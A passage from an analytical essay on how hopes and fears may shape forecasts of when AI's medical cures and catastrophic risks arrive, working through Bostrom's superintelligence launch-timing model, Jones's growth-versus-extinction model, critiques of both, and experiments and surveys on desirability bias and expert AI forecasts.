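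If the theory is right, Coxon's alarm is weaker evidence than it first seemed, because he wasn't neutral before he saw the technology. He could still be right. He had a financial reason to stay at Anthropic: Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he gave up his shares to leave, and Goertzel says he left two months before they were due to vest. Attention is a more plausible reward than money, since Coxon hopes to work on explaining the next few years of AI to the public. The funding links are also ambiguous, because one of the people behind Good Ventures was an early investor in Anthropic.

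Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, had made a broader argument about motives in a 2019 essay that described short AI timelines as a scam. She thought several pressures pushed forecasters toward earlier dates. A company or institute that says AGI is near can attract money and attention, while researchers who point out the limits of current methods, as Marcus did, face hostility from colleagues. People who say their reasons are too dangerous to publish can't easily be checked. As a sign of how far the distortion had spread, she cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected the "singularity", a runaway acceleration of technology, within ten years.

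One of her readers objected to the word "scam" because it treats an honest person with an unconscious bias as a liar. The same reader pointed out that many people with short timelines worked at non-profits, and that foolish optimism among executives wouldn't make AGI further away. Someone answered that non-profits and academics have an even stronger incentive than businesses to call a technology dangerous, because they sell advice on handling it. Others thought Taylor could have written an equally convincing essay about long timelines. Long timelines were the respectable view in 2019, and researchers who remembered earlier collapses in funding were afraid of looking like part of the hype.

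Another objection was that people may prepare for an early date without thinking it the most likely, because it would leave them less time to get ready. One reader proposed a sensible compromise on secrecy, in which a forecaster could publish the probabilities and say how much of the reasoning was private, without revealing technical ideas.

Six years later, one of the participants admitted having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical effects. The boosters had been right about the direction, so a reader who dismissed their forecasts because of the pressures Taylor described would have been wrong, even if all those pressures were real.

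Her theory also explains less about the reverse pattern than it seems to. Someone with an incentive to say that AGI is near has the same incentive to say that both the danger and the cures are near. To explain why somebody expects the danger early and the cures late, a critic needs a second motive that affects only the cures. Dread might be that motive, if frightened people find good news hard to believe. But Javorsky and Harris each lost a parent to cancer, and that would give most people a strong wish to believe in a cure.

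### Does doubting the cures make delay look free?

A more specific motive comes from the argument over a pause. Harris describes how supporters of rapid development talk about an "invisible graveyard" of people AI could have saved if nobody had slowed it down. If superintelligence can cure cancer, he says, anyone who wants to slow it down "is essentially letting people die".

The obvious reply from the other side is that someone who wants a pause has a motive to doubt the cures before looking at any biology. If there are no cures to delay, a pause can't cause deaths by delaying them. Javorsky's argument is even more convenient for supporters of a pause, because she says the race takes money away from research that works, so slowing it down might save lives.

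The reply is a fair warning, but it doesn't rebut the checkable parts of her case. Cancer trials take years no matter who designed the drug or whether the person saying so wants a pause. The reply is stronger against her claim that superintelligence would add little, because nobody has tested a superintelligence. Doubt about how much it would help also doesn't make delay harmless. Cancer kills almost ten million people a year, so a 10% chance that superintelligence would bring a complete cure one year sooner would save about a million lives in expectation.

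People can support a pause without denying any of this. Yudkowsky says that people would die because of a delay if the machine were safe, and Coxon calls a ban costly. Javorsky could say the same and still oppose the race, but she would then need to estimate the danger and weigh it against those deaths.

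## One launch date for both: Bostrom's calculation and what moving a date does to it

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) uses years of life as a common unit to weigh a possible catastrophe against the deaths that a delay would cause. He concludes that, on his assumptions, launching a superintelligence could lengthen the average person's life even if it would probably kill everyone. This shocked some of his admirers, because his 2014 book had persuaded many people to worry about superintelligence.

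Bostrom compares the choice of whether to build superintelligence to a heart patient's decision about a risky operation. The patient may die in surgery but will die of the disease without it. About 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence isn't safe either. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds it, everyone dies, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

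Bostrom treats the launch as a single moment, when either it goes badly and everyone dies or it goes well and death rates fall. Because both outcomes have the same date, nobody can bias the result by moving only one of them earlier. He also counts only people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, and leaves future generations for later work.

### Where the 97% comes from

Global life expectancy is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30, so Bostrom assumes the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence. He supposes that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average (1 divided by 0.0007), and most would eventually die in accidents or from other causes unrelated to age.

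Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97%

At a 97% risk, people survive in only three of every 100 possible futures, but they live so long in those three that the average across all 100 is 42 years, which is still more than 40.

Bostrom also tries a much smaller benefit, in which people live another 60 years instead of 40. The limit then falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

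When *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* appeared on the forum LessWrong, a reader took the first figure to mean that a 97% risk was acceptable. Bostrom replied that the figure shows only when launching would raise life expectancy. He added that his simplest model leaves out a lot, including how people feel about gambling with their lives. Few people, for example, would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

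### How long to wait

A company could also delay the launch while researchers made the system safer. In the next version of the model, 2.5% of people (one in 40) die each year before launch, and safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before the cures arrive. The best time to launch is when those two effects balance, which happens once the risk has fallen to

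(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the formula gives 19%. The launch should therefore wait eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and more than nine years if it starts at 50%.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
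|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

(Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31. A LessWrong reader who re-ran the model spotted the mistake.)

A long wait is unnecessary if safety progress is very fast and nearly pointless if it is very slow. If the chance that launching kills everyone is 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the best choice under the model is to launch immediately.

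Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest just after AGI is built, when researchers have the finished system to test. In his more detailed scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after that, then more and more slowly. The best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work into secret military programmes, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

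All of these waiting times depend on how fast safety research reduces the risk. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured this. Gan imagines a regulator who promises to cap the monthly risk and to delay AI by no more than a year. In Gan's example, the final model would be 57 times more dangerous than the cap allows, so safety research must halve the danger almost six times. That takes at least 17 months even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety, and the deadline leaves 30 months for everything. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

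### Moving the cures

Bostrom doesn't calculate what happens when the cures and the catastrophe come at different times after launch. The figures that follow, which are not in his paper, extend his simplest model and keep its constant death rates.

Bostrom expects AI just short of AGI to reduce death rates slowly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then time to reach most of the world. But in his model, a superintelligence cuts the death rate on the day it launches.

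Suppose a catastrophe would still come at launch, but the cures take ten years. If 2.5% of people die each year, 77.9% of those who survive the launch will live to see the cures (e^(−10/40) = 0.779). Because the death rate is constant, anyone alive when the cures arrive could expect another 40 years without them, so each person gains 1,360 extra years from the cures.

Life expectancy after a safe launch: 40 + 0.779 × 1,360 = 1,099 years

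Highest risk worth taking: 1 − 40/1,099 = 96%

If the cures add only 20 years, the same steps give a life expectancy of 40 + 0.779 × 20 = 55.6 years and a limit of 1 − 40/55.6 = 28%, down from 33%.

With a 30-year lag, 47.2% of people live to see the cures. Life expectancy after a safe launch is then 682 years with the large benefit and 49.4 years with the small one, and the limits fall to 94% and 19%.

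The delay hardly matters if the cures bring more than a thousand years of life, because even a small chance of living that long outweighs everything else. If they bring 20 years, a 30-year delay reduces the risk worth taking by more than two fifths. A speaker who promises better cancer drugs but not immortality therefore needs to be much more careful about dates.

### Moving the catastrophe

Now suppose the cures arrive at launch, but the catastrophe, if it happens, comes 50 years later. People assume something close to this when they expect the benefits soon and the danger in the distant future.

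With the smaller benefit, people can expect 60 years of life after launch, and 43.5% of them will still be alive at year 50 (e^(−50/60) = 0.435). A catastrophe would cost each of those people the 60 years they still had to expect, or 26.1 years when averaged over everyone alive at launch. Launching raises life expectancy if

60 − 26.1x > 40, which means x < 20/26.1 = 77%

Moving the catastrophe by 50 years raises the limit from 33% to 77%, even though neither the machine's safety nor the quality of the cures has improved.

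With the larger benefit, launching is the better choice under the model even if the machine is certain to kill everyone. About 96.5% of people would still be alive at year 50, and a catastrophe then would reduce the average life from 1,400 years to about 49, which is still more than the 40 years expected without a launch.

| When the cures come | When the catastrophe would come | Highest risk worth taking if cures bring 1,400 years | Highest risk if they bring 60 years |
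|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | At launch | 97% | 33% |
| 10 years later | At launch | 96% | 28% |
| 30 years later | At launch | 94% | 19% |
| At launch | 50 years later | 100% | 77% |
| 10 years later | 50 years later | Over 99.9% | 65% |

The second and last rows both put the cures ten years after launch. With the smaller benefit, someone who thinks a failed launch would kill people immediately should accept a risk of up to 28%, while someone who thinks the deaths would come 50 years later should accept up to 65%. Two people who agree about the medicine and the chance of disaster could therefore reach opposite conclusions about launching because they disagree about when the deaths would come.

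The 49-year result looks absurd, mostly because of whose deaths the model counts. At year 50, everybody younger than 50 would have been born after the launch, so the model gives their deaths no weight. The model's constant death rate also gives an eight-year-old and an 80-year-old the same 40 years to live. This hides the fact that the 80-year-old would gain decades from this launch, while the eight-year-old would probably lose some.

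Predicting a late catastrophe is also harder to justify than predicting a late cure. A superintelligence would be capable of causing a catastrophe once it is running, so someone who expects it to be harmless for 50 years and then kill everyone has to explain what would restrain it for so long. If the answer is good safeguards, they should say so and lower their probability of a catastrophe.

### What discounting adds

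Economists often discount future benefits and harms as investors discount future profits, and 3% a year is an ordinary rate. At that rate, a benefit five years away counts for 86% of its full value (1 ÷ 1.03⁵), and a harm 50 years away counts for 23% (1 ÷ 1.03⁵⁰). The harm would therefore have to be nearly four times as large as the benefit to cancel it out.

When the benefits and risks share a launch date, discounting lowers the highest risk worth taking in Bostrom's model, because most of the 1,400 years lie in the distant future while the risk is immediate. Discounting years of life at 3% means adding 0.03 to the yearly death rate. Life without launch is then worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03) = 18.2 discounted years, and life after a successful launch is worth 1/(0.0007 + 0.03) = 32.6. The highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 1 − 18.2/32.6 = 44%. Bostrom's tables show the same effect: discounting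 changes the best choice from launching at once to never launching if the risk stays at 50%, and to waiting 29 years if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year.

But moving the catastrophe 50 years away reverses the effect. With the smaller benefit of 20 extra years, the 60 years of life after launch are worth 21.4 discounted years, and certain death at year 50 reduces that only to 19.3. Life without a launch is worth 18.2, so launching is still better even if the catastrophe is certain.

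The arithmetic is correct, and many economists would defend the 3% discount rate. But the choice of rate distorts the comparison much less when the speaker gives honest dates. A speaker who dates the danger too late makes it look smaller, and discounting then shrinks it further.

Bostrom found one case in which discounting favours haste even with a single launch date. If life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer, an impatient person has more reason to want it soon. If such life is twice as good and the discount rate stays at 3%, launching at once is again the best choice in his model when the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year.

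### Jones: growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones had asked a similar question in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), with wealth as the main benefit. In his example, each year of using AI makes people 10% richer but brings a 1% chance of human extinction, and he asks when they should stop using it.

He starts from government and academic estimates, which imply that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. Another year of AI therefore brings a gain worth 10% of a year's consumption and a 1% chance of losing something worth six times a year's consumption, which is an expected loss of 6%. The gain is larger, so people should carry on. But as they get richer, they value their lives more highly compared with extra spending, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

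How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to people. If every doubling of income is worth the same, they should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise* quotes Jones calling this result surprising. If each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. And if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss starts at 12%, more than the gain, so they should never run the AI.

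Jones, like Bostrom, puts AI's benefits and risks on the same schedule. His simple model applies both the growth and the extinction risk immediately. He also writes that AI seems most likely to threaten human survival in the futures where it raises living standards most, so someone optimistic about AI's power has a reason to worry more.

Longer lives change his results greatly, because extra money loses its value to people much faster than extra years of life do. If AI could double people's lifespans, even fairly cautious people might accept a chance of extinction above 10%, according to the LessWrong post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*. The case for taking a big risk therefore depends much more on cures than on wealth, so the date of the cures is especially important.

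Counting only people alive today doesn't always favour haste. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per head. Someone who cares nothing for future generations could still want governments to spend enormous sums on AI safety.

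### "The costs of caution"

The journalist Kelsey Piper had made the case for speed in 2023, without a model, in her essay "The costs of caution". A Twitter user had objected to the proposed pause on behalf of people with terminal illnesses, and she thought the objection deserved a proper answer. She wrote that tens of thousands of scientists work on medicine today, but AI could supply hundreds of millions of researchers better than any of them. She argued that anyone who expected a cure for cancer by 2200 should see a good chance of one within years of such systems arriving.

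Piper still wanted to slow down. Her grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought faster AI might be their best hope of living much longer, but the risk of an irreversible catastrophe seemed too high. She also said that the hopes and the fears both depend on AI that can do everything people can do and much more.

One reader objected that trials and manufacturing would delay the cures, as they had the Covid vaccines. Another replied that a five-year lag hardly matters, because if AGI arrived in 2035 and the cure took until 2040, the cure would still come 160 years early. That holds for humanity as a whole, but a patient who dies in 2038 would not benefit. A third reader, who had thought about the question while his wife was dying, still favored caution.

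Piper and Bostrom agree on most of the facts. They differ mainly because Piper gives weight to a loss that humanity could never recover from, while Bostrom's calculation treats extinction as the deaths of about eight billion people who would have died anyway.

### People who don't exist yet

Many of Bostrom's critics think leaving out future generations decides the answer in advance. If a calculation counts only the people alive today, and only superintelligence can save them from ageing, it will favour building it. One LessWrong reader pointed out that earlier generations following the same reasoning would have risked everything for a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity might not have survived.

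Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue that this view is the whole truth, and that he had written several papers from the opposite view. He thinks it is worth working out what each view implies before combining them. He added that governments already spend far more on living citizens than on future ones. His critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction, and that almost any politician would call it a disaster if everyone became infertile.

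Another reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculated that Bostrom's preference for short delays doesn't hold if people care even modestly about those who aren't born yet. In Bostrom's model, someone who faces a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year should wait eight months, and can then expect about 1,120 more years of life. If that person would give up a tenth of those years to make humanity safer, the wait becomes 11 years. The risk at launch falls from about 19% to about 6%, and the person can still expect around 1,000 years.

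### Nobody asked the patient

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. A heart patient decides whether to have surgery, but a company that launches a superintelligence makes the decision for eight billion people. Häggström thinks the company should at least have the agreement of a solid majority. He doubts that most people would agree, because he expects them to refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000.

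The AI researcher Jan Kulveit raised the related point that people want more than years of healthy life, and that many want their children to do well or the world not to end. Bostrom replied that analysing an operation is still useful even though the patient has the right to decide, and that his analysis doesn't depend on who makes the final choice. He also thought people's concern for their children, which favours waiting, might roughly cancel out their concern for ageing parents, which favours haste.

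That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it doesn't justify the comparison with surgery. A failed operation kills only the patient, whereas a failed AI launch could kill everyone. The comparison also suggests a free choice, though people who object to the launch can't opt out of its risks. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison and drop the qualifications, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. Häggström dreads policymakers reading the paper.

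### How big is the prize?

Bostrom wrote that he had picked 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise despite a very high risk. The exact number matters less in his fuller models, because they discount the future and give less weight to each extra year. It matters much more in the simplest model. Replacing 1,400 years with 60 in his formula increases the best wait from eight months to almost 11 years for a person who faces a 20% risk falling by 10% a year.

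The average also depends on everyone getting the cures. If only half the world gets them, the average person has 720 years left after a successful launch in the large case and 50 in the small one, and the limits fall to 94% and 20%. If only 3,000 billionaires get them, the average rises from 40 years to about 40.0005, and the highest risk worth taking is roughly one in 78,000.

Several readers complained that Bostrom had neglected other ways to live longer. He does model a world in which medicine improves before the launch, and he finds that people should then wait longer, in some cases decades longer. But he doesn't estimate how likely such improvement is. On LessWrong he agreed that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to delay, though he noted that progress had been slow so far.

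This objection matters most for people who expect cures soon from narrow AI and danger much later from superintelligence. If narrow tools can deliver the cures, patients will get them whether or not anyone launches a superintelligence, so the cures belong on both sides of the comparison. Someone who expects the cures first because narrow AI will deliver them can't also count them as a reason to build superintelligence. Suppose narrow tools raise life expectancy from 40 years to 50 without a launch, and a superintelligence would raise it to 60. The highest risk worth taking is then 1 − 50/60, or 17%, down from 33%.

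## What experiments and surveys show about wishful dating

In the small-benefit version of Bostrom's model, delaying the catastrophe by 50 years more than doubled the risk that seemed worth taking, so it matters whether people's wishes affect when they expect AI's benefits and harms to arrive. Someone who wants the cures might expect them sooner, and someone who likes AI might think its dangers are far off. Psychologists have tested similar ideas, but they have mostly asked people how likely something is or how large a risk is, and hardly ever when it will happen.

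### Wanting and expecting

Desirability bias is people's tendency to judge an outcome more likely because they want it. In the classic test, the experimenter tells people what share of the cards in a deck are marked and whether drawing a marked card will win or lose them something, then asks them to predict the next card. People predict a marked card more often when it would win them something, even though they know the odds.

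Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed the research in *Psychological Bulletin* in 2007. They found that most of the good evidence for the bias came from these card experiments. Elsewhere the results were mixed, and when people gave a probability instead of a yes or no, their wishes usually made little difference. In 2010 Windschitl, Krizan and two colleagues published five more experiments and suggested an explanation. They thought people mostly judge the odds realistically but pick the outcome they want when they have to guess.

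If that is right, the wording of questions about AI matters a lot. People asked "When will AI cure cancer?" have to guess, because the believable answers range from the early 2030s to never. Asking "What is the chance of a cure by 2036?" leaves less room for wishful thinking.

The card experiments may also understate the problem, because people can find few reasons to expect a marked card. Someone who wants early cures can spend years reading the most encouraging papers, and Kunda thought motivated reasoning works through this kind of selective search.

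In the field study *Hope Over Experience* (2011), Cade Massey, Joseph Simmons and David Armor collected predictions from American football fans in each week of the 2008 season. The researchers rewarded good predictions, and the fans saw the results every week. The fans were still too optimistic about their favourite teams, and the bias was as strong after four months as after four weeks.

Someone who predicts in 2026 that AI will cure cancer by 2036 gets far less feedback than a football fan, so experience is even less likely to correct the forecast. But the fans were loyal to a team, and a scientist or executive may care more about being right than a fan does.

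### Liking and feeling safe

The best evidence on whether people play down the dangers of things they like comes from two experiments on the affect heuristic, judging something by one's overall feeling about it. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) starts from the observation that people tend to rate useful technologies as safe and dangerous ones as useless, even though technologies with large benefits can be either safe or dangerous.

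In the first experiment, 54 Australian psychology students rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, including cars, pesticides and solar power. Half of them had about five seconds for each rating. The correlation between a typical student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 in the hurried group and −0.33 among students who could take their time. (A correlation of −1 would mean that benefit ratings fell in perfect step as risk ratings rose, and 0 would mean no relationship.) The difference could fairly easily have been due to chance.

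In the second experiment, which is more relevant to AI, Finucane and colleagues gave more than 200 University of Oregon students a short text about each of three technologies: nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each student read only about risks or only about benefits, but rated both the risks and the benefits before and after reading. One text described nuclear power's good safety record without mentioning its benefits. Students who read it lowered their average rating of nuclear power's risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale and also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02.

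Across the 12 combinations of text and technology, the correlation between the two changes was −0.75. That figure overstates the effect on individuals because it is based on group averages. The texts changed the rating they were meant to change only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction in 45% of cases, did not change in 31% and moved in the opposite direction in 23%.

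Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, published their plan and then repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Most of the effect replicated.

| What people read | Rating the text didn't mention | Average change on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| The benefits are high | Risk | −0.62 |
| The benefits are low | Risk | −0.14 (the theory predicted a rise) |
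| The risks are high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| The risks are low | Benefit | +0.74 |

So a person who hears only about AI's cures may come to see AI as somewhat safer. The largest change in the table was among people who read about dangers, who lowered their rating of the benefits by a full point. Warnings about AI could therefore make listeners doubt the cures even if the speaker never mentions medicine. Reading that the benefits were low did not make the risks look higher, so doubts about the cures probably don't explain much fear of AI.

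Efendic and colleagues caution that neither experiment proves feelings are the cause. People may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", or they may report their overall balance of risk and benefit whichever one they are asked about. A change of about 0.6 on a ten-point scale is also small compared with the gap between a danger ten years away and one centuries away. Participants also rated how large a risk was, not when it would arrive. Someone can think a reactor accident very unlikely and still accept that it could happen tomorrow.

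Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes interviews with users of its Claude models in 159 countries. Hope and alarm about AI tended to exist within the same person rather than divide people into camps. An AI conducted the interviews, and people who choose to use Claude aren't typical of the public.

Anthropic also surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* reports that 48% put curing diseases among their three biggest hopes for AI, and 64% worried about job losses. These add up to 112%, so at least 12% of respondents had both the hope and the worry. The figures don't show when respondents expected cures or job losses.

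### Just in time for the forecaster

In 2007, Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, turned an old joke about technologists' hopes for immortality into a "law" that favourable predictions about future technology fall just within the forecaster's own lifetime. He named it after Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, and the journalist Joel Garreau. Maes had noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds to computers tended to predict the breakthrough for around the time they would turn 70.

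In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people tend to predict human-level AI will arrive just before their own expected death. They compared 95 dated predictions with the predictors' life expectancies and found no cluster just before expected death.

"How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To" found that more than a third of forecasters put human-level AI between 15 and 25 years away. A 60-year-old who says "20 years" can hope to live to see it, but so can a 30-year-old, who would then have decades left. People probably still joke that forecasters expect AI just before their own deaths because they remember the older forecasters, whose predictions fit the joke.

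Armstrong and Sotala's result is good evidence against one kind of wishful dating, in which people want to live to see the event, but it leaves other motives open. A prediction of twenty years is convenient at any age because it is close enough to attract interest and funding, and far enough away that few people will check it. It may also be an honest way of saying "not soon, but I can imagine it".

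Their data also contain only one date per forecaster, for the arrival of human-level AI, so anyone who expects it to bring both cures and danger has given the same date for both. A better test of wishful dating would separate forecasters who look forward to human-level AI from those who dread it, and check whether the second group tends to predict that it will arrive just after their own deaths.

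### Anthropic's staff and the public

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its employees and the public mostly the same questions. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the results, reports samples of 1,334 employees and 10,980 American adults. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that the two groups had very different expectations for 2030.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
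|---|---|---|
| Expect AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| Expect AI able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030 | 5% (workers) | Over half |
| Say a task now takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |

Wishful thinking could explain the gap, since employees of an AI company gain if it succeeds, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when it ran the survey. But the gap could also exist because people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to apply for jobs there. If Americans who expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 were about 16 times as likely as other Americans to end up among the staff who answered, that alone would raise the share expecting one from 39% to 91%. That ratio is large, but Anthropic's founders started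 the company because they expected very powerful AI, and few people would join if they thought that was nonsense.

Experience with AI could also explain some of the gap. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, so the staff showed no sign of relying on secret knowledge of its abilities. But far more of the staff reported large time savings. A programmer who can now do a week's work in a day has reason to expect further gains, though programming may be a poor guide to the rest of the economy. The survey can't separate the effects of hope, recruitment and experience, and all three could influence the same person.

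Sacher and colleagues report that among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that the link was very similar in the two groups. This result is more useful for studying selective dating, because if the staff had expected AI's abilities to arrive early but discounted the harm out of wishful thinking, the link should have been weaker among them.

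This is the closest of these surveys to a direct test, because the same people judged both AI's abilities and a harm that would follow from them. But it covers only a harm that is easy to connect with those abilities, since anyone who imagines AI doing their job will think of unemployment. Someone might accept that link and still not expect loss of control until the next century. The published findings include no dates for such dangers.

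In *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, the researchers fed each person's answers into Anthropic's own economic model. The median forecast for US growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. The respondents didn't choose those numbers, and many might reject them. Beliefs about how much time AI saves accounted for the largest part of the gap.

### The forecasting panel

The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth round, from April and May 2026.

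The Institute defined AGI as an affordable system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The typical expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if that happened. People often quote 2050 without the condition. An expert who gives both figures is assigning only a 40% chance to AGI by 2050 (half of 80%) and reaches even odds in about 2057.

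The panel also judged whether AI would be good or bad for the United States over the next 20 years, so those judgments can be compared with the dates it gave.

| Group | Median date for AGI, if before 2100 | Median date for AI that reliably does eight-hour software tasks | Expect AI to have a positive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2047 | 2028 | 69.8% |
| Experts | 2050 | 2030 | 57.5% |
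| Public | Not given | 2037 | 42.0% |

The more hopeful groups gave earlier dates, which is what wishful dating would produce. But with only three groups, the rankings by hopefulness and by date would match by chance one time in six. The order also counts against financial interest as the explanation, because the superforecasters, who are on the panel for their accuracy and not because they build AI, were the most hopeful and gave the earliest dates. Good forecasters might have noticed how fast AI was improving and also thought it would do more good than harm.

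The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) also found no systematic differences between the forecasts of the panel's computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy. That counts against the pressure Jessica Taylor described, which should push people in industry towards earlier dates. The pressure may still affect the heads of AI companies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of these leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Company heads have the largest financial stake, but they also see their newest models first, and either could explain the gap.

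The panel's record is a stronger reason to doubt that hope leads experts to predict AI advances too early, because they have mostly underestimated its progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 14% on a set of difficult programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three older tests.

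Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic and the company's AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

Those forecasts are all about what AI can do in a test or a proof, and a person can be too cautious about test scores while being too hopeful about medicine. So the record counts against wishful thinking in predictions of when AI will gain a capability, but not in predictions of when it will have an impact, which include most promises about cures.

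The Forecasting Research Institute also had to correct one of the panel's best-known results, a reported 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It had asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later choose the rapid scenario as the best description of events. A panellist who was certain that 23% would choose it, and that most would choose a slower one, would answer 23% even while giving rapid progress almost no chance. The Institute revised the report after readers pointed this out.

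### Has anyone compared the two dates?

Several projects have asked the same people about AI's arrival and its dangers, but none appears to have published a correlation between people's dates for a benefit and their dates for a danger.

The largest survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues cite, comes close to testing for wishful dating. In autumn 2023, it asked 2,778 researchers about the speed of AI progress and its consequences. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of something as bad as human extinction. Most of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good outcome. Many of these researchers seem not to have let general optimism or pessimism decide both answers. But they were estimating how likely the outcomes are, not when they would happen, so a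 5% chance of extinction could refer to 2035 or 2135.

According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in a 2022 tournament in which they spent four months forecasting catastrophic risks and trying to persuade one another. They also answered questions about AI timelines, so the organisers' data could show whether people who expected AI sooner also saw more danger.

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a smaller project that asked the right kind of questions. Eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI would speed up its own development and how that would affect society. With 18 people, though, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.47 in either direction before anyone could confidently tell it from chance.

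In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how likely 24 kinds of AI harm were to become catastrophic within a fixed period, from late 2025 to late 2030. On average, the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance if organisations took no further precautions. Some of these figures may be too high. If the 18 harms were independent, a 10% chance of each would mean an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. But the harms overlap a lot, and a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. The experts rated only harms, so nobody can compare their answers with when they expect benefits such as a cure for cancer.

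A published correlation between the dates people forecast for AI's cures and for its dangers would need careful interpretation, because people who expect fast progress will tend to date both early, whether or not they are being selective. It would be more informative to compare people who agree on when a given capability will exist. If those most enthusiastic about AI put the cures closer to that date and the dangers further from it, their feelings may be affecting their forecasts, though they may also know more about medicine or have more faith in safeguards.

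Researchers could run an experiment based on the design of Finucane and colleagues. They would give half the participants, chosen at random, a text about AI's medical benefits, then ask everyone to estimate the chance of a serious AI disaster by 2030, 2040 and 2060. Because of the random assignment, differences in knowledge or career couldn't explain the result.

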